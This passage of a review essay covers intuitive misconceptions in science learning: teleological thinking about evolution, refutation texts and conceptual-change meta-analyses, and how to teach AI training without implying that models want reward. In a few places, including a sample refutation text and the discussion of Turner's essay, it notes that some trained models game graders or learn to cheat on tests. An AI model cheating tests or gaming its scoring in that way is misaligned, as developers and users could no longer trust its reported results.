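| Intuitively true | Humans are descended from tree-dwelling creatures | Humans are descended from chimpanzees |
| Intuitively false | Humans are descended from sea-dwelling creatures | Humans are descended from plants |

Intuition and science agree on the statements about tree-dwelling creatures and plants, but disagree on those about chimpanzees and sea-dwelling creatures. The students were an average of 0.44 seconds slower when the two disagreed, and less accurate in every subject. On evolution, they judged 72% of the statements correctly when intuition and science agreed, but only 47% when the two disagreed, slightly worse than guessing. This suggests that learning a scientific theory doesn't overwrite the intuitive one. If it did, the students should have found both kinds of statement about equally easy.

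Shtulman and Valcarcel conclude that scientific theories suppress intuitive ones without replacing them. Shtulman and Harrington report that when the experiment was later repeated with 150 students, the conflict appeared for 86% of the 50 concepts tested. Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think* discusses a simpler explanation, that people learn counterintuitive ideas less thoroughly and so take longer to recall them, but points to two results against it. The students with the best overall accuracy were especially slow on the counterintuitive statements, and university biology professors took longer to classify plants as living than one would expect of people who know this perfectly well.

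Shtulman and Harrington gave the same task to 48 older adults, including ten science professors. The table shows how much less accurate and slower each group was when a statement conflicted with intuition.

| Group | Loss of accuracy | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 science professors | 9 points | 0.46 seconds |
| 11 humanities professors | 13 points | 0.82 seconds |
| 27 adults in other occupations | 20 points | 0.72 seconds |

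Expertise clearly improved accuracy, but the differences in delay were not statistically significant, and Shtulman and Harrington conclude that the scientists experienced the conflict much as others did. The study included only ten science professors, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

Calling these people experts is also a problem. Shtulman and Young (2024) point out in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* that many of the scientists in such studies were answering questions outside their own fields. A string theorist, for example, may think about the origins of moss no more often than anyone else.

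Shtulman and Young tested whether the conflict between intuitive and scientific answers can be reduced. They had undergraduates judge statements about life and matter, such as whether air has weight. In one study of 100 students, about two thirds saw images between the statements. Those who saw scientific diagrams, such as an arrow representing gravity, judged the counterintuitive statements more accurately than those who saw everyday pictures, such as dumbbells, but no faster. In another study, 138 students became more accurate but no faster after a lesson that refuted common misconceptions. The students apparently got better at choosing the scientific answer, but the intuitive one still interfered.

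#### What this predicts for AI researchers

If the same holds for training, an expert on policy gradients could reject the statement "a model trained with reward wants reward" but take longer to do so than with an equally false statement that has no intuitive appeal. Under time pressure, or in an informal talk, the same expert might accept it. This would help explain why Turner and his critics disagreed so much about how common the mistake was, since a researcher could give the right answer to the survey that one critic proposed and still reason from the wrong assumption while focused on something else.

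The prediction is weaker for AI researchers than for the scientists in these experiments. Researchers who train models work with reward every day, so their expertise is much closer to the question. Also, children form the intuitive theories that Shtulman studies about familiar things such as animals, air and heat, so a belief about neural networks would have to get its strength from an older intuition, presumably about people and animals. Even if researchers did slip under time pressure, we could infer little from that about the quality of their considered work.

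### Testing for a common cause

None of the studies of evolution, purpose or training described so far measured both kinds of error in the same people, so a common cause is still a conjecture. The similarity between the errors is some evidence for it, but unrelated gaps in people's knowledge could also produce similar answers.

*Explaining “Why” Matters* (Elgamal, Brown and Kelemen, 2026) describes two views of misconceptions that lead to different expectations here. On one view, knowledge is fragmented, and people make errors because they lack or misremember particular facts. Someone's errors about how beetles evolve would then reveal little about their errors about how chatbots are trained. On the other view, many errors come from systematic intuitive tendencies, so people who make one kind of error should tend to make the other.

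Researchers could test this by adapting Shtulman and Valcarcel's task. They would ask the same people about both processes, using statements such as these.

| Intuition and science | Can this change a model's weights? | Can this change the mix of colours in a beetle population? |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | Training on new examples | Birds eating more green beetles than brown ones |
| Both no | Renaming the model | Someone photographing the beetles |
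| Intuition yes, science no | The model trying hard to answer a question | Green beetles needing camouflage |
| Intuition no, science yes | A reply that scores zero in training | Brown beetles leaving 1% more offspring |

A pilot study would have to check that people without special knowledge find the answers in the last two rows counterintuitive. Each participant then gets a score for each process, calculated as their accuracy on statements where intuition and science agree minus their accuracy on statements where they disagree. For example, someone who correctly judges 85% of the statements about training in the first group and 60% in the second scores 25 points.

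If the errors have a common cause, people with a large gap for evolution should also have a large gap for training. But good students may do well on both, so the researchers would need a third subject for comparison, such as fractions. The result would support a common cause only if the gaps for training and evolution correlated more strongly with each other than with the gap for fractions. The study would need about 190 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2.

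Additions to the design could help separate the candidate causes. If a preference for purposes is responsible, both gaps should grow under time pressure and be larger in people who accept that the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life. If Chi's account is right, the gap for evolution should correlate with errors about other processes that nobody directs, such as spreading ink, more strongly than the gap for training does. To test the effect of vocabulary, the researchers could add statements about reward and replace the word "reward" with "update multiplier" for a random half of the participants. If the word causes the errors, that half should make fewer errors about training and just as many about evolution.

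Stern and colleagues used a different method that researchers could also adapt. In an implicit association test, people sort words as fast as possible using two keys, and the researchers vary which categories share a key. Stern and colleagues tested 169 secondary school students with words about genetics or the environment and words about goals or chance. They calculated

D = (average time with unexpected pairings − average time with expected pairings) / standard deviation of the times

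The expected pairing was genetics with goals. A student who averaged 0.78 seconds on the expected pairings and 0.9 seconds on the unexpected ones, with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, would have a D of 0.4. The researchers found a moderate association between genetics and goals. A similar test could compare evolution with AI training, but the training results would be harder to interpret, because people might associate training with goals either because they believe that models strive or because they know that developers have goals.

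An experiment that changed one kind of error and measured the other would be stronger evidence than any correlation. In *Means to an end*, some participants first completed an exercise that drew attention to teleological thinking. They then accepted fewer teleological misconceptions, and the researchers suspect that the exercise accidentally worked as a refutation. Researchers could randomly assign people to a similar exercise that dealt only with plants and animals, and then ask them about AI training. If that group made fewer errors about training, that would be good evidence that the two kinds of error share a cause. If the exercise reduced only the errors about evolution, the causes might be different, or both errors might come from a single tendency but people might not apply what they had learned to an unfamiliar subject.

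## What corrects a stubborn misconception in science teaching?

To test whether correcting errors about evolution also corrects errors about training, researchers would need a lesson that reliably corrects the errors about evolution. Science educators have been looking for such lessons since the 1970s, because students can learn the right answer and keep the misconception it was meant to replace. For example, a student may learn that mutations are undirected and still think that beetles turn brown because they need to hide. Researchers use the term "conceptual change" for revising an existing idea rather than only adding new facts to it.

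*Thirty years of conceptual change research in biology* (Aleknavičiūtė, Lehtinen and Södervik, 2023) cites a count of 86 theories of how conceptual change happens, some of which differ only slightly. Most of the teaching methods researchers have tested are meant to create a conflict with the student's idea, build on ideas the student already has, or move a topic into a different category.

### Creating a conflict

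In 1982, George Posner and colleagues proposed four conditions for conceptual change. Theirs is still the theory that biology educators cite most often.

1. The student is dissatisfied with the existing idea.
2. The new idea is intelligible, so the student can say what it means.
3. It is plausible, so it could be true given what else the student knows.
4. It is fruitful, because it explains or predicts more than the old idea did.

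A teacher who follows this theory asks students for a prediction, shows them that it fails, and only then explains the scientific account. An experiment that Joshua and Esther Lederberg published in 1952 would suit a lesson on the belief that antibiotics make bacteria resistant. Bacteria grow into separate colonies on a dish without antibiotic. The experimenter presses a piece of velvet onto that dish and then onto several dishes with antibiotic. This copies every colony to the same position on each new dish. Before showing the result, the teacher asks which colonies will survive.

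The surviving colonies appear in the same few positions on every dish. If contact with the drug had made bacteria resistant, either all the colonies would have survived or different ones would have survived on each dish, so the survivors must have been resistant before they were exposed to the drug. The teacher can then explain variation and selection, and ask students to apply the explanation to a new problem, such as insects that survive a pesticide.

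Posner's theory describes when people change their minds but not how. The method also depends on students noticing the conflict. Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues suggest that computer simulations and games did less well than other methods in their review because they often left students to discover the conflict by themselves.

### Building on ideas that already work

Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, argued in 1993 that beginners have a loose collection of simple ideas from everyday experience, such as the idea that springy things push back, rather than a theory that a teacher could overturn. These ideas are useful in some situations and misleading in others. On this view, a teacher should find an idea that already works and extend it step by step to the difficult case.

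Many students deny that a table pushes up on a book lying on it, because the table seems to just be in the way. A well-known lesson by the physics educator John Clement starts with a hand pressing down on a spring, where students readily agree that the spring pushes back. They then consider a book on a soft foam pad, and a book on a thin board that sags a little. When they return to the table, they can think of it as a very stiff spring.

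Whether a teacher should challenge students' ideas or build on them depends partly on how organised those ideas are. If students hold a coherent Lamarckian theory, the teacher can refute it. Boersma and Geraedts concluded that students instead put together an explanation when someone asks for one. If so, it may be more useful to help them choose better ideas to put it together from.

### Moving an idea to another category

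Michelene Chi traces many misconceptions to people putting a process in the wrong broad category, and she proposes teaching the right category first. A teacher might begin with traffic jams, because students have few fixed beliefs about them. Each driver only reacts to the car in front, and none intends to cause a jam. The jam can move backwards along the road while every car in it moves forwards. Once students can describe this kind of process, the teacher presents natural selection as another example. Birds eat beetles one at a time, and nothing directs the change in the beetle population.

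Simulations are useful here because students can follow individuals and the population at once. Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues list an evolution lesson in which ten primary-school pupils used a computer model of this kind. The lesson had no control group, so it provides little evidence of how well the approach works.

### Refuting a misconception in writing

Some of these ideas can be applied in a refutation text, a short text that states a misconception, says that it is wrong and explains the correct account. One about the beetles might read: "Many people think that the beetles turned brown because they needed to hide. This is wrong, because needing a colour does not produce it. Some beetles were already brown, and birds ate fewer of them." A plain expository text would contain only the last sentence.

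Mason and Geller (2025), in *Overcoming Science Misconceptions*, tested how much the refutation adds. They asked 95 undergraduates to mark statements as true or false. Six were common misconceptions about science, and the rest were true. Every student then read refutation texts on three of the misconceptions and plain texts on the other three. The plain version of each text left out the refutation in the first paragraph but was otherwise almost identical. The table shows how often students marked the misconceptions as true.

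| | Refutation text | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 61% | 66% |
| Immediately afterwards | 21% | 40% |
| Two weeks later | 29% | 45% |

After two weeks, belief had fallen by 32 percentage points for misconceptions that the students had seen refuted and by 21 points for the others. Much of the improvement therefore came from the clear explanation rather than the refutation. The refutation still made a worthwhile difference, though it added only one statement to a text of 250 to 450 words.

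Students who found a text surprising were more likely to give up the misconception, but finding it confusing was unrelated to whether they did. This fits the idea that people pay more attention when they discover they were wrong. But surprise was not assigned at random, and students who were about to change their minds may have reported more surprise.

Other research also suggests the contrast matters. Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues describe a genetics study of 195 pupils in which a text that did not explicitly contrast the misconception with the scientific idea failed to produce conceptual change.

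The evidence is mixed on how long the benefits last. In *Comprehension and learning from refutation and expository texts* (2011), undergraduates who read a refutation text about energy learned more than those who read a standard text, as measured by a delayed test. Mason and Geller cite four studies in which the benefits lasted, including one by Asterhan and Resnick that taught evolution to 100 university students. They also cite three in which belief in the misconception returned to its original level.

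### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. Since the studies use different tests, researchers first convert each result to a common scale, and the meta-analyses of conceptual change use Hedges' g:

g = correction × (average score of the taught group − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose two groups of 20 students take a test with a standard deviation of 4 points. The group that read a refutation text averages 13.5, and the group that read a plain text averages 12. The difference of 1.5 points is 0.375 standard deviations. Multiplying this by 0.98 to correct for a slight upward bias in small samples gives a g of about 0.37.

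This is also close to the average that Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024) found for correct beliefs after reading. Their paper, *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, combined 294 effects from 71 articles, 18 of them unpublished. Schroeder and Kucera (2022) had earlier found a similar average from 44 comparisons in *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*. Two meta-analyses of broader teaching methods found much higher averages. Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues covered biology, and Pacaci and colleagues (2023) covered science in general in *Effectiveness of conceptual change strategies in science education*.

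The last column of the table converts g into the share of the comparison group that an average student in the taught group would outperform, assuming scores follow a bell curve. If the teaching had no effect, this would be 50%.

| Meta-analysis | Teaching method | Participants | g | Share outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacaci and colleagues | Conflict, bridging or category change | 18,051 | 1.10 | 86% |
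| Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues | Conceptual change lessons in biology | 3,841 | 0.75 | 77% |
| Schroeder and Kucera | Refutation text | 3,869 | 0.41 | 66% |
| Danielson and colleagues | Refutation text | 10,265 | 0.37 | 64% |

Pacaci and colleagues' figure comes from 218 studies. A statistical adjustment for likely bias reduced it to 0.93, which is still large. But only nine of the studies tested category change, so the result is mostly about the other two approaches. Category change, the remedy researchers most often recommend for evolution, therefore has the least evidence of the three.

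An average can hide large differences between studies. A prediction interval gives the range in which the effect in a new, similar study would probably fall. In Pacaci and colleagues' analysis, it runs from −0.19 to 2.38, so a teacher who tries one of these methods could get anything from a slightly worse result than usual to a very large benefit.

For refutation text, the interval runs from −0.53 to 1.26, so in some settings a refutation text may also do worse than a plain one. Danielson and colleagues still describe the advantage as consistent, because none of the 26 features they examined, including the subject, the students' level of education and the delay before the test, clearly changed it. But the studies' results varied by more than chance would explain, and the researchers could not find out why. Some comparisons also included too few studies to reveal much. Only five studies, for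 example, took place outside North America and Europe.

Danielson and colleagues suggest that refutation texts work because they bring the old idea and the new one to mind together, so that readers can compare them. They infer this partly because other explanations failed, and recommend that future studies test the idea by measuring readers' working memory. They found no sign that refutations commonly backfire by strengthening a misconception. They also found no reliable effect on attitudes or emotions, but only seven studies measured either.

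### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference between 0.37 and 1.10 comes from what the comparison groups received. Danielson and colleagues included only studies that compared a refutation text with another text on the same content. In the biology review, the comparison groups received ordinary teaching that did not address misleading prior ideas.

The effect of this choice is visible when the method and subject are roughly the same. Refutation texts had an average effect of 0.81 in the 12 biology studies that compared them with ordinary teaching, but 0.43 in Danielson and colleagues' 21 studies of texts on the life sciences. The biology lessons also often included a discussion with the teacher, while Danielson and colleagues excluded studies with interactive teaching. The higher figure therefore reflects the effect of a whole lesson, not just a refutation.

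The choice of test could also matter. Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues found an average effect of 0.83 on tests that check whether students have given up a misconception and 0.53 on tests that only check whether they have learned new facts, although the difference could be due to chance. They had expected the opposite, because revising an idea should be harder than adding one. They suggest that questions about misconceptions may be closer to what the lessons covered. If so, a high score may partly reflect practice with the test's subject matter. For refutation texts, Danielson and colleagues found no clear difference between open questions and multiple choice.

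Small studies inflate the averages further. In the biology review, the effect shrank steadily as the number of participants grew.

| Participants in the study | Number of studies | g |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 60 | 10 | 1.10 |
| About 60 to 120 | 15 | 0.75 |
| More than about 120 | 8 | 0.27 |

Publication bias would produce this pattern. Suppose a lesson's true effect is g = 0.27 and journals publish only statistically significant benefits. With 20 students in each group, a result must reach a g of about 0.64 to be significant, so only studies that greatly overestimate the effect get published, and their average is about 0.8. With 100 students in each group, a g of 0.28 is enough, and the published average is about 0.4. Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues found statistical signs of this bias. Small and medium-sized studies with negligible or negative results seemed to be missing.

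Small studies may also show larger effects because researchers can supervise a method more closely in one classroom than in ten. The pattern alone cannot show how much of the difference is due to bias. Danielson and colleagues found no clear evidence of publication bias, perhaps because they had searched for unpublished work. The average effect was 0.31 in the unpublished studies they found and 0.39 in the published ones.

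Good evidence supports an effect of about 0.4 for refutation texts compared with equally informative plain texts. The averages of 0.75 and 1.10 for whole lessons compared with ordinary teaching are probably too high. The large biology studies suggest a much smaller benefit, but there are only eight. Evolution lessons had an average effect of 0.70, based on only six studies.

These results also do not show that the benefits last. Only 16% of the 96 papers in the biology review included a delayed test. Nearly half of the papers had no control group, so they could not contribute to the average. Danielson and colleagues add that correcting one false statement may leave the thinking behind it unchanged. A student might learn from a text that need does not make bacteria resistant, and still think that beetles are a certain colour because they need to be.

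### Undergraduate courses that challenge purpose-based thinking

Some courses therefore try to correct the general habit of explaining traits by purpose. A professor at a public college in the southeastern United States did this in a semester-long course on evolution and human health. The lectures defined teleological reasoning and contrasted design explanations with evolutionary ones for traits such as the giraffe's neck and walking upright. In three weekly quizzes, students had to find the design explanations in a list of statements and correct them. They also looked for such explanations in their reading and in what the professor and other students said, and wrote about their own tendency to think this way.

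Fifty-one students took the course over three years, and 32 students in the same professor's physiology course were the comparison group. Both groups completed questionnaires in the first and last weeks of the semester. The researchers measured purpose-based thinking mainly by how strongly students agreed with 20 unwarranted statements from Kelemen's study of physical scientists. They measured understanding of natural selection with a standard multiple-choice test. Six of the test's 20 questions had teleological themes, so the researchers analysed these separately to avoid counting the same answers towards both measures.

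By the end of the course, students agreed less with the unwarranted statements, understood natural selection better and were more accepting of evolution. These changes were statistically significant compared with the physiology group. Many students wrote that they had not known about teleological reasoning before and now noticed it in themselves.

However, the physiology course did not teach the principles of evolution. The comparison therefore shows that the evolution course as a whole worked, but not that its attention to purpose-based thinking was the reason. A better comparison would be the same evolution course without the quizzes and discussions about purpose-based thinking. The students had also chosen their courses, and those who signed up for evolution may have been more willing to change their minds.

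Kelemen's scientists accepted more unwarranted explanations when they had to answer quickly, but the students in this course answered the questionnaire without a time limit, and they had spent a semester learning to spot such explanations. The students may have become better at rejecting them on reflection, which would still be useful, without losing the tendency to think that way. The last questionnaire came at the end of the course, so it cannot show whether the improvement lasted.

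An earlier course used the history of biology for the same purpose. In 1995, Jensen and Finley reported on 42 university students who compared Lamarck's and Darwin's explanations of cases such as the giraffe's neck. The students gave fewer teleological explanations afterwards, but the study had no control group or delayed test.

### Picture books for young children

Teachers could also explain natural selection before purpose-based explanations become a habit. Schools usually wait until adolescence to teach it, partly because it seems too complicated for young children. In 2014, Kelemen and colleagues tested this assumption with picture books for children aged five to eight.

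The book is about pilosas, invented animals that catch insects with their trunks. At first, most of them have wide trunks and a few have thin ones. The climate changes, and the insects move into narrow tunnels underground that only thin trunks can reach. Pilosas with thin trunks eat well and have many young, who inherit the thin trunks, while those with wide trunks have few young or starve. After many generations, most pilosas have thin trunks.

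The story includes the steps that people tend to leave out when they explain a trait by need. The trunks differ before the change, no animal's trunk becomes thinner, and thin trunks spread because the animals with them have more young. The researchers asked the children to explain the change and then a similar change in an animal that was not in the book. The children learned the basic logic and could apply it to the new animal, and they still could three months later.

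Later studies tried longer sequences of books. Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues list one with 20 kindergarten children and 17 primary-school pupils, and another with 68 primary-school pupils. Both included delayed tests, but only the larger one had a control group, so some of the improvement in the smaller one could come from answering similar questions several times.

According to Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues, books of this kind give the scientific explanation without mentioning misconceptions, so they are not refutation texts. That approach may suit young children, for whom there is little evidence on refutation. Danielson and colleagues found only three studies that measured the change in elementary pupils' beliefs, and could not distinguish the average effect of 0.21 from zero.

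A memory that lasts three months is encouraging, but it doesn't show that early lessons prevent errors in adolescence. To find out, researchers would have to follow the children for years and compare them with others who learned about natural selection at the usual age.

### Should students suppress purpose-based thinking or regulate it?

Educators disagree about what these lessons should achieve. If purpose-based explanations are errors, teachers should try to eliminate them and avoid using them in class. This gives students a simple rule, which helps because many may take figurative language literally. A student who never says that a trait exists "in order to" do something cannot go from using the phrase as shorthand to believing that the trait was designed.

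But the rule would also exclude the sound explanations that Kampourakis calls selection teleology. Teachers may not be able to eliminate intuitive ideas anyway, since these ideas seem to persist after people learn the scientific ones.

The biology educator Leonardo González Galli and colleagues therefore proposed in 2020 that students should learn to regulate purpose-based thinking, or teleology. This requires them to know what teleology is, recognise where it is and isn't appropriate, and control their own use of it. They call this attitude metacognitive vigilance.

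The course on evolution and human health followed this proposal, and its class discussions show how difficult the proposal can be to apply. Some students objected to a textbook sentence in which adaptations "evolve to" promote health only to the extent that health helps an individual have more surviving offspring. The class concluded that the sentence was acceptable because the passage described natural selection. When a student said that walking upright evolved so that early humans could move with less effort, the class judged this to be a design explanation, but the student could have meant that those who walked more efficiently had more offspring.

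Regulation is more demanding for students than suppression, and there is little evidence on whether they can learn it. The course's results don't show which of the two students learned, because a student who had learned to reject every purpose-based explanation would have scored as well on the 20 unwarranted statements as one who had learned to tell good explanations from bad. The questionnaire also included five correct purpose-based statements. Students who had learned to regulate their thinking should have kept accepting these while rejecting the other 20, but the researchers did not analyse the answers to the five.

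## How should training be explained so that these errors do not take hold?

Teachers who explain AI training have much less research to draw on than biology teachers. The lessons researchers have tested mostly address where a model's answers come from and seldom address its goals.

### Lessons that researchers have tried

*Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (Nicolas Pope and Matti Tedre, 2026) describes a homework exercise in which first-year computing students at a Finnish university trained a small language model. Their tool, the Little Language Machine, runs a network with a few million weights in a web browser. Students choose a text collection, such as Shakespeare or children's stories, and within minutes the model's output changes from random characters to fairly coherent sentences. Before and after the homework, students explained how and why language models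 sometimes produce incorrect or nonsensical text.

The researchers sorted 162 pairs of answers by the kind of explanation they gave. Mentions of misconceptions, such as the idea that the model searches the web or mistranslates from English into Finnish, fell from 37 to 10. Explanations based on training data rose from 20 to 62. The study had no control group, so some of the change could come from answering the same questions twice. It also had no delayed test.

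The students' new explanations also reflect the tool they used. They often wrote that the dataset was too small or the training too short. Those are obvious weaknesses of a model trained for a few minutes on a laptop, but they explain less about the errors of a commercial model trained on trillions of words. The researchers also did not ask students what the model was trying to do. A student could blame the training data for an error and still believe that the model wants to give good answers.

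In *Impact of a Data-driven Teaching Approach on 9th Graders Conceptual Understanding*, Marx, Leonhardt and Bergner (2026) tested 83 German pupils before and immediately after a three-hour workshop, again without a control group. The pupils trained an image classifier to recognise 3D-printed figurines, tested it and improved their data. Their average score rose from 26.4 to 31.0 out of 51. Fewer of them now thought that a model keeps learning while people use it, an idea close to the striving belief. But many still thought that a model stores its training examples and looks them up. The workshop focused on data and covered little of what happens inside a model, which teaching would need to address to correct beliefs about goals.

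*TrainYourSnakeAI* (Hinojosa, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) taught 71 middle-school pupils about reinforcement learning by letting them set the parameters of a program that learns to play the video game Snake. Of the 50 who had not known about reinforcement learning, 30 could describe it adequately afterwards. That is encouraging, but a pupil could give a fair description of how reward guides learning and still think that the snake learns because it wants points.

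In another lesson, pupils aged 11 to 12 play the part of the learning agent. *Jumpy* (Vielsack, Landman and Kohn, 2026) presents a game in which two players steer cups of hot chocolate towards a flag and collect marshmallows. The pupils are not told how scoring works and have to work out the aim of the game from a score that rises with each marshmallow and falls with each move. The 38 pupils who took the lesson rated themselves more familiar with the terms "reward function", "agent" and "reinforcement learning" than did 64 pupils who had attended unrelated workshops. The researchers did not test what the pupils understood by these terms.

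This lesson could teach the errors it should prevent. A pupil may watch the score, want to raise it and infer from it what the designers intended. The beliefs that a model wants reward and that it reads reward as a message attribute the same behaviour to the model. The researchers recommend discussing how pupils and AI systems learn differently, and note that pupils reason their way to a better strategy while a program improves gradually. That discussion would also need to explain that a policy trained in the usual way doesn't see the score.

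The same risk arises with adults. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, randomly assigned 274 Americans to watch a video on the history of AI or to spend about 15 minutes playing the role of a language model in training. The players predicted words, imitated model answers and chose between replies, and saw their loss or reward change after each choice. Afterwards, they rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70 on average, compared with 51.4 for the video group. The researchers did not test participants again later or ask them what a model wants.

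One study did measure beliefs about a machine's intentions. In *Unplugged Activities on Machine Learning and Their Evaluation Through Mental States Attribution*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2026) gave children aged 9 to 12 an hour of paper tasks at two Italian fairs. The tasks included sorting fictional fish into classes and picking the photographs from which a machine could best learn to recognise dogs. Before and after the tasks, 104 of the children answered 26 questions about an ocean-cleaning robot, such as whether it can understand.

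Afterwards, the children credited the robot with slightly more ability to learn, decide and understand. Their scores for intentions and desires did not change significantly, although the paper's conclusion lists this category among those that fell. The tasks covered classification and never mentioned reward, so this result doesn't show that such beliefs are hard to change through teaching.

But explaining the mechanism may not be enough. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 adults to watch no video or one of three short videos about language models. One video presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text, and another presented them as tools. Neither changed how much people attributed 40 mental capacities, including having intentions, to the models.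 The third video presented them as companions and raised these attributions. A second study with 604 people found the same pattern. It may therefore be easier to lead people to believe that a model has intentions than to change their minds afterward.

### A refutation text about reward

Refutation texts are a promising alternative because they address a misconception directly, and in science teaching they work somewhat better than plain explanations. The closest test on AI is by Kreinsen, Rabe and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Conceptual Change regarding Artificial Intelligence in Computer Science Education*. They divided 76 German secondary school students into an experimental and a control group, and those who worked with a text of this kind agreed more with the idea it presented. According to Marx and colleagues, the improvement concerned the belief that developers program all of a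 model's behaviour. Applying the method to beliefs about reward is an extrapolation. A text on the reward-wanting belief might read:

In the usual method of training with reward, an AI model writes several answers, and a scoring program gives each one a number called the reward. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The model does not normally receive the reward. Many people think that a model trained this way must want reward, but it can tend to give such answers without aiming at reward. Some models do come to act on beliefs about what will score well. They may have read about scoring before this training began, and if acting on such beliefs earns high scores, training can strengthen the habit. A model can also learn to cheat on a test simply because cheating scored well, whether or not it wants reward.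 To find out what a particular model pursues, researchers have to test it in situations where different aims would lead to different behaviour.

The second sentence rejects the inference but leaves the conclusion open, because some models do act on what they believe their grader rewards. Simply saying "this is wrong" would suit the belief that bacteria become resistant because they need to, which is false of all bacteria. The text also has to explain how training updates the weights, because a reader who loses one explanation of why reward works will need another.

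Unlike most refutations, this text includes a second paragraph about models that do seek reward. A reader who already holds the belief might remember only that some models seek reward, and feel confirmed. Without the paragraph, however, readers would be unprepared for such models.

### What each tool corrects and what it may plant

Teachers can also choose different words, analogies and demonstrations. The table gives the expected effects of four of these tools, based mostly on how each one works. Toy agents are the only tool of the four for which there is some direct evidence of the errors that learners make.

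| Tool | Error it should weaken | Error it may plant |
|---|---|---|
| Saying "reinforcement" instead of "reward" | A model wants its reward | Every positive score strengthens the behaviour that earned it |
| Comparing training to selection | A model changes by trying, or by reading the teacher's intention | A model pursues whatever training selected for |
| The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin | A model pursues whatever earned it reward | Training always produces the wrong goal |
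| Training a toy agent | Developers program the behaviour directly | The agent wants its score, and visible success is the same as learning |

"Reinforcement" names an effect on behaviour, so it is less likely than "reward" to suggest that the model enjoys something. In his 2022 essay, Turner went further and replaced "reward" with "cognition-updater". But neither term describes the number itself well. A reward equal to the baseline, for example, reinforces nothing. Learners will also meet "reward" in every textbook, so avoiding the word only postpones the problem. It would be better to introduce "reward" and "reinforcement" together and show in a worked example that the reward is a number used to calculate the update.

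The comparison with selection has a precedent in biology teaching. *Natural Selection is a Sorting Process* (Price, 2013) describes an activity in which students classify processes as creative or sorting, which helps them give up the idea that adaptations arise from need. A teacher could do the same for training by laying out eight of a model's attempts at a problem and only then scoring them. The model doesn't need to try harder or guess what the teacher meant for the exercise to work.

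The comparison does not prevent the selected-goal belief and may encourage it. If developers selected a model for honest answers, it sounds natural to say that the model aims at honesty. Like the story of breeding dogs, the comparison also leaves out that training calculates the direction of each weight change.

The coin example is better for the selected-goal belief. The lesson can start with a prediction, like the conceptual change lessons that create a conflict. Teachers describe the agent's training and ask learners where it will go when the coin is somewhere else. Most will presumably answer "to the coin". Showing only the failure could suggest that trained goals are always wrong, so the lesson should also show how much varying the coin's position in training helped.

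#### Designing a toy agent

Learners can watch a toy agent train, but they can easily misread what they see. In *A Game-Based Approach for Helping Designers Learn Machine Learning Concepts* (2020), participants changed a maze while an agent was learning to cross it. Twelve of them did not understand which earlier attempts still affected the agent. One made a path safe by stopping the ghosts there from moving, and when the agent kept avoiding the path, he blamed the learning rate. He had not reset the agent, so it was still acting on what it had learned from earlier attempts.

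*Grounding Insight* (2026) reanalysed the 816 answers about learning robots from the study by Hilpert and colleagues. Observers often mistook exploration for randomness or a lack of goals, and concluded that the robot was not learning. They tended to equate learning with visible success.

Displaying an agent's rewards can also mislead people about how other models work. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested several ways of explaining a game-playing agent's decisions, and some participants saw bars showing the rewards it expected. Of the thirteen participants who remarked that the agent was driven to maximise its score, nine had seen the bars. All thirteen were roughly right about this agent, which chose actions by their estimated reward, but it would be a mistake to assume the same of a language model trained with policy gradients.

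Learners may also compare the agent's learning with their own. After training a virtual robot in *ARtonomous* (2022), 14 of 15 middle-school pupils could describe an agent that learns from rewards, penalties or experience, and four mentioned their own learning as an example of reinforcement learning. The comparison makes the idea familiar, but a pupil who learns to win a prize may assume that the robot does too.

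These findings suggest some design choices, though nobody has tested them together:

- Show the reward beside the change in the weights and not beside the agent, so that it looks like part of the training program.
- Provide a switch that turns training off while the agent keeps acting, so that learners can see that practice alone changes nothing.
- Display what the agent has kept from earlier attempts, and make learners choose whether to reset it.
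- Let them move the target after training and predict where the agent will go.

The simplest toy agent can be built from matchboxes, without a computer. *Using Matchboxes to Teach the Basics of Machine Learning* (2022) discusses the advantages and limits of this idea, which Martin Gardner described in 1962. In a typical version, each matchbox stands for one position in a small board game and contains coloured beads for the possible moves. A player draws a bead at random, makes that move, and removes the bead if the move led to defeat. The boxes come to play well, but few people would suppose that a matchbox wants to win.

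But each position has its own box, so what happens in one box doesn't affect the others. In a new position, the machine moves at random. A teacher therefore can't use it to show how a network carries a mistaken goal into a new situation, and would need the coin example for that.

### When a correction goes too far

A lesson can remove one error and leave the opposite error behind. Turner reports that this happened with his own essay. Some readers took reports of "reward hacking" as a refutation, as if the essay had denied that models would game specifications. He drafted a post admitting that some of his predictions had failed, then remembered that the essay was not about specification gaming.

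He again blames the word "reward", and thinks few people would have seen a contradiction if the usual phrase had been "specification gaming". He also accepts that an author is responsible for being clear. One person's account doesn't show how many readers made the mistake, but it is striking that he nearly lost sight of a distinction he drew himself.

The title *Reward is not the optimization target* sounds like a claim about every system, which may have contributed to the misconception that no model could ever seek reward. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the claim to methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, but someone who remembers only the title will miss that limit.

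Marx and colleagues measured an overcorrection. After their workshop, significantly fewer pupils accepted the correct statement that a text model uses rules it has learned itself. The researchers suggest that the workshop emphasised developers' decisions so strongly that pupils underestimated how much the model learns itself. A lesson that keeps repeating that a model "only" does what the training program made it do could have the same effect.

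Corrections can also make people generally suspicious. In the study by Fan and colleagues, people who had played the role of a language model later talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money out of them for no reason, or recommended a hotel. Their odds of being persuaded were 42% lower than the control group's, but the effect did not differ between honest and manipulative persuasion. The researchers regard this as a possible limitation, because AI systems can also persuade people to do things that are good for them.

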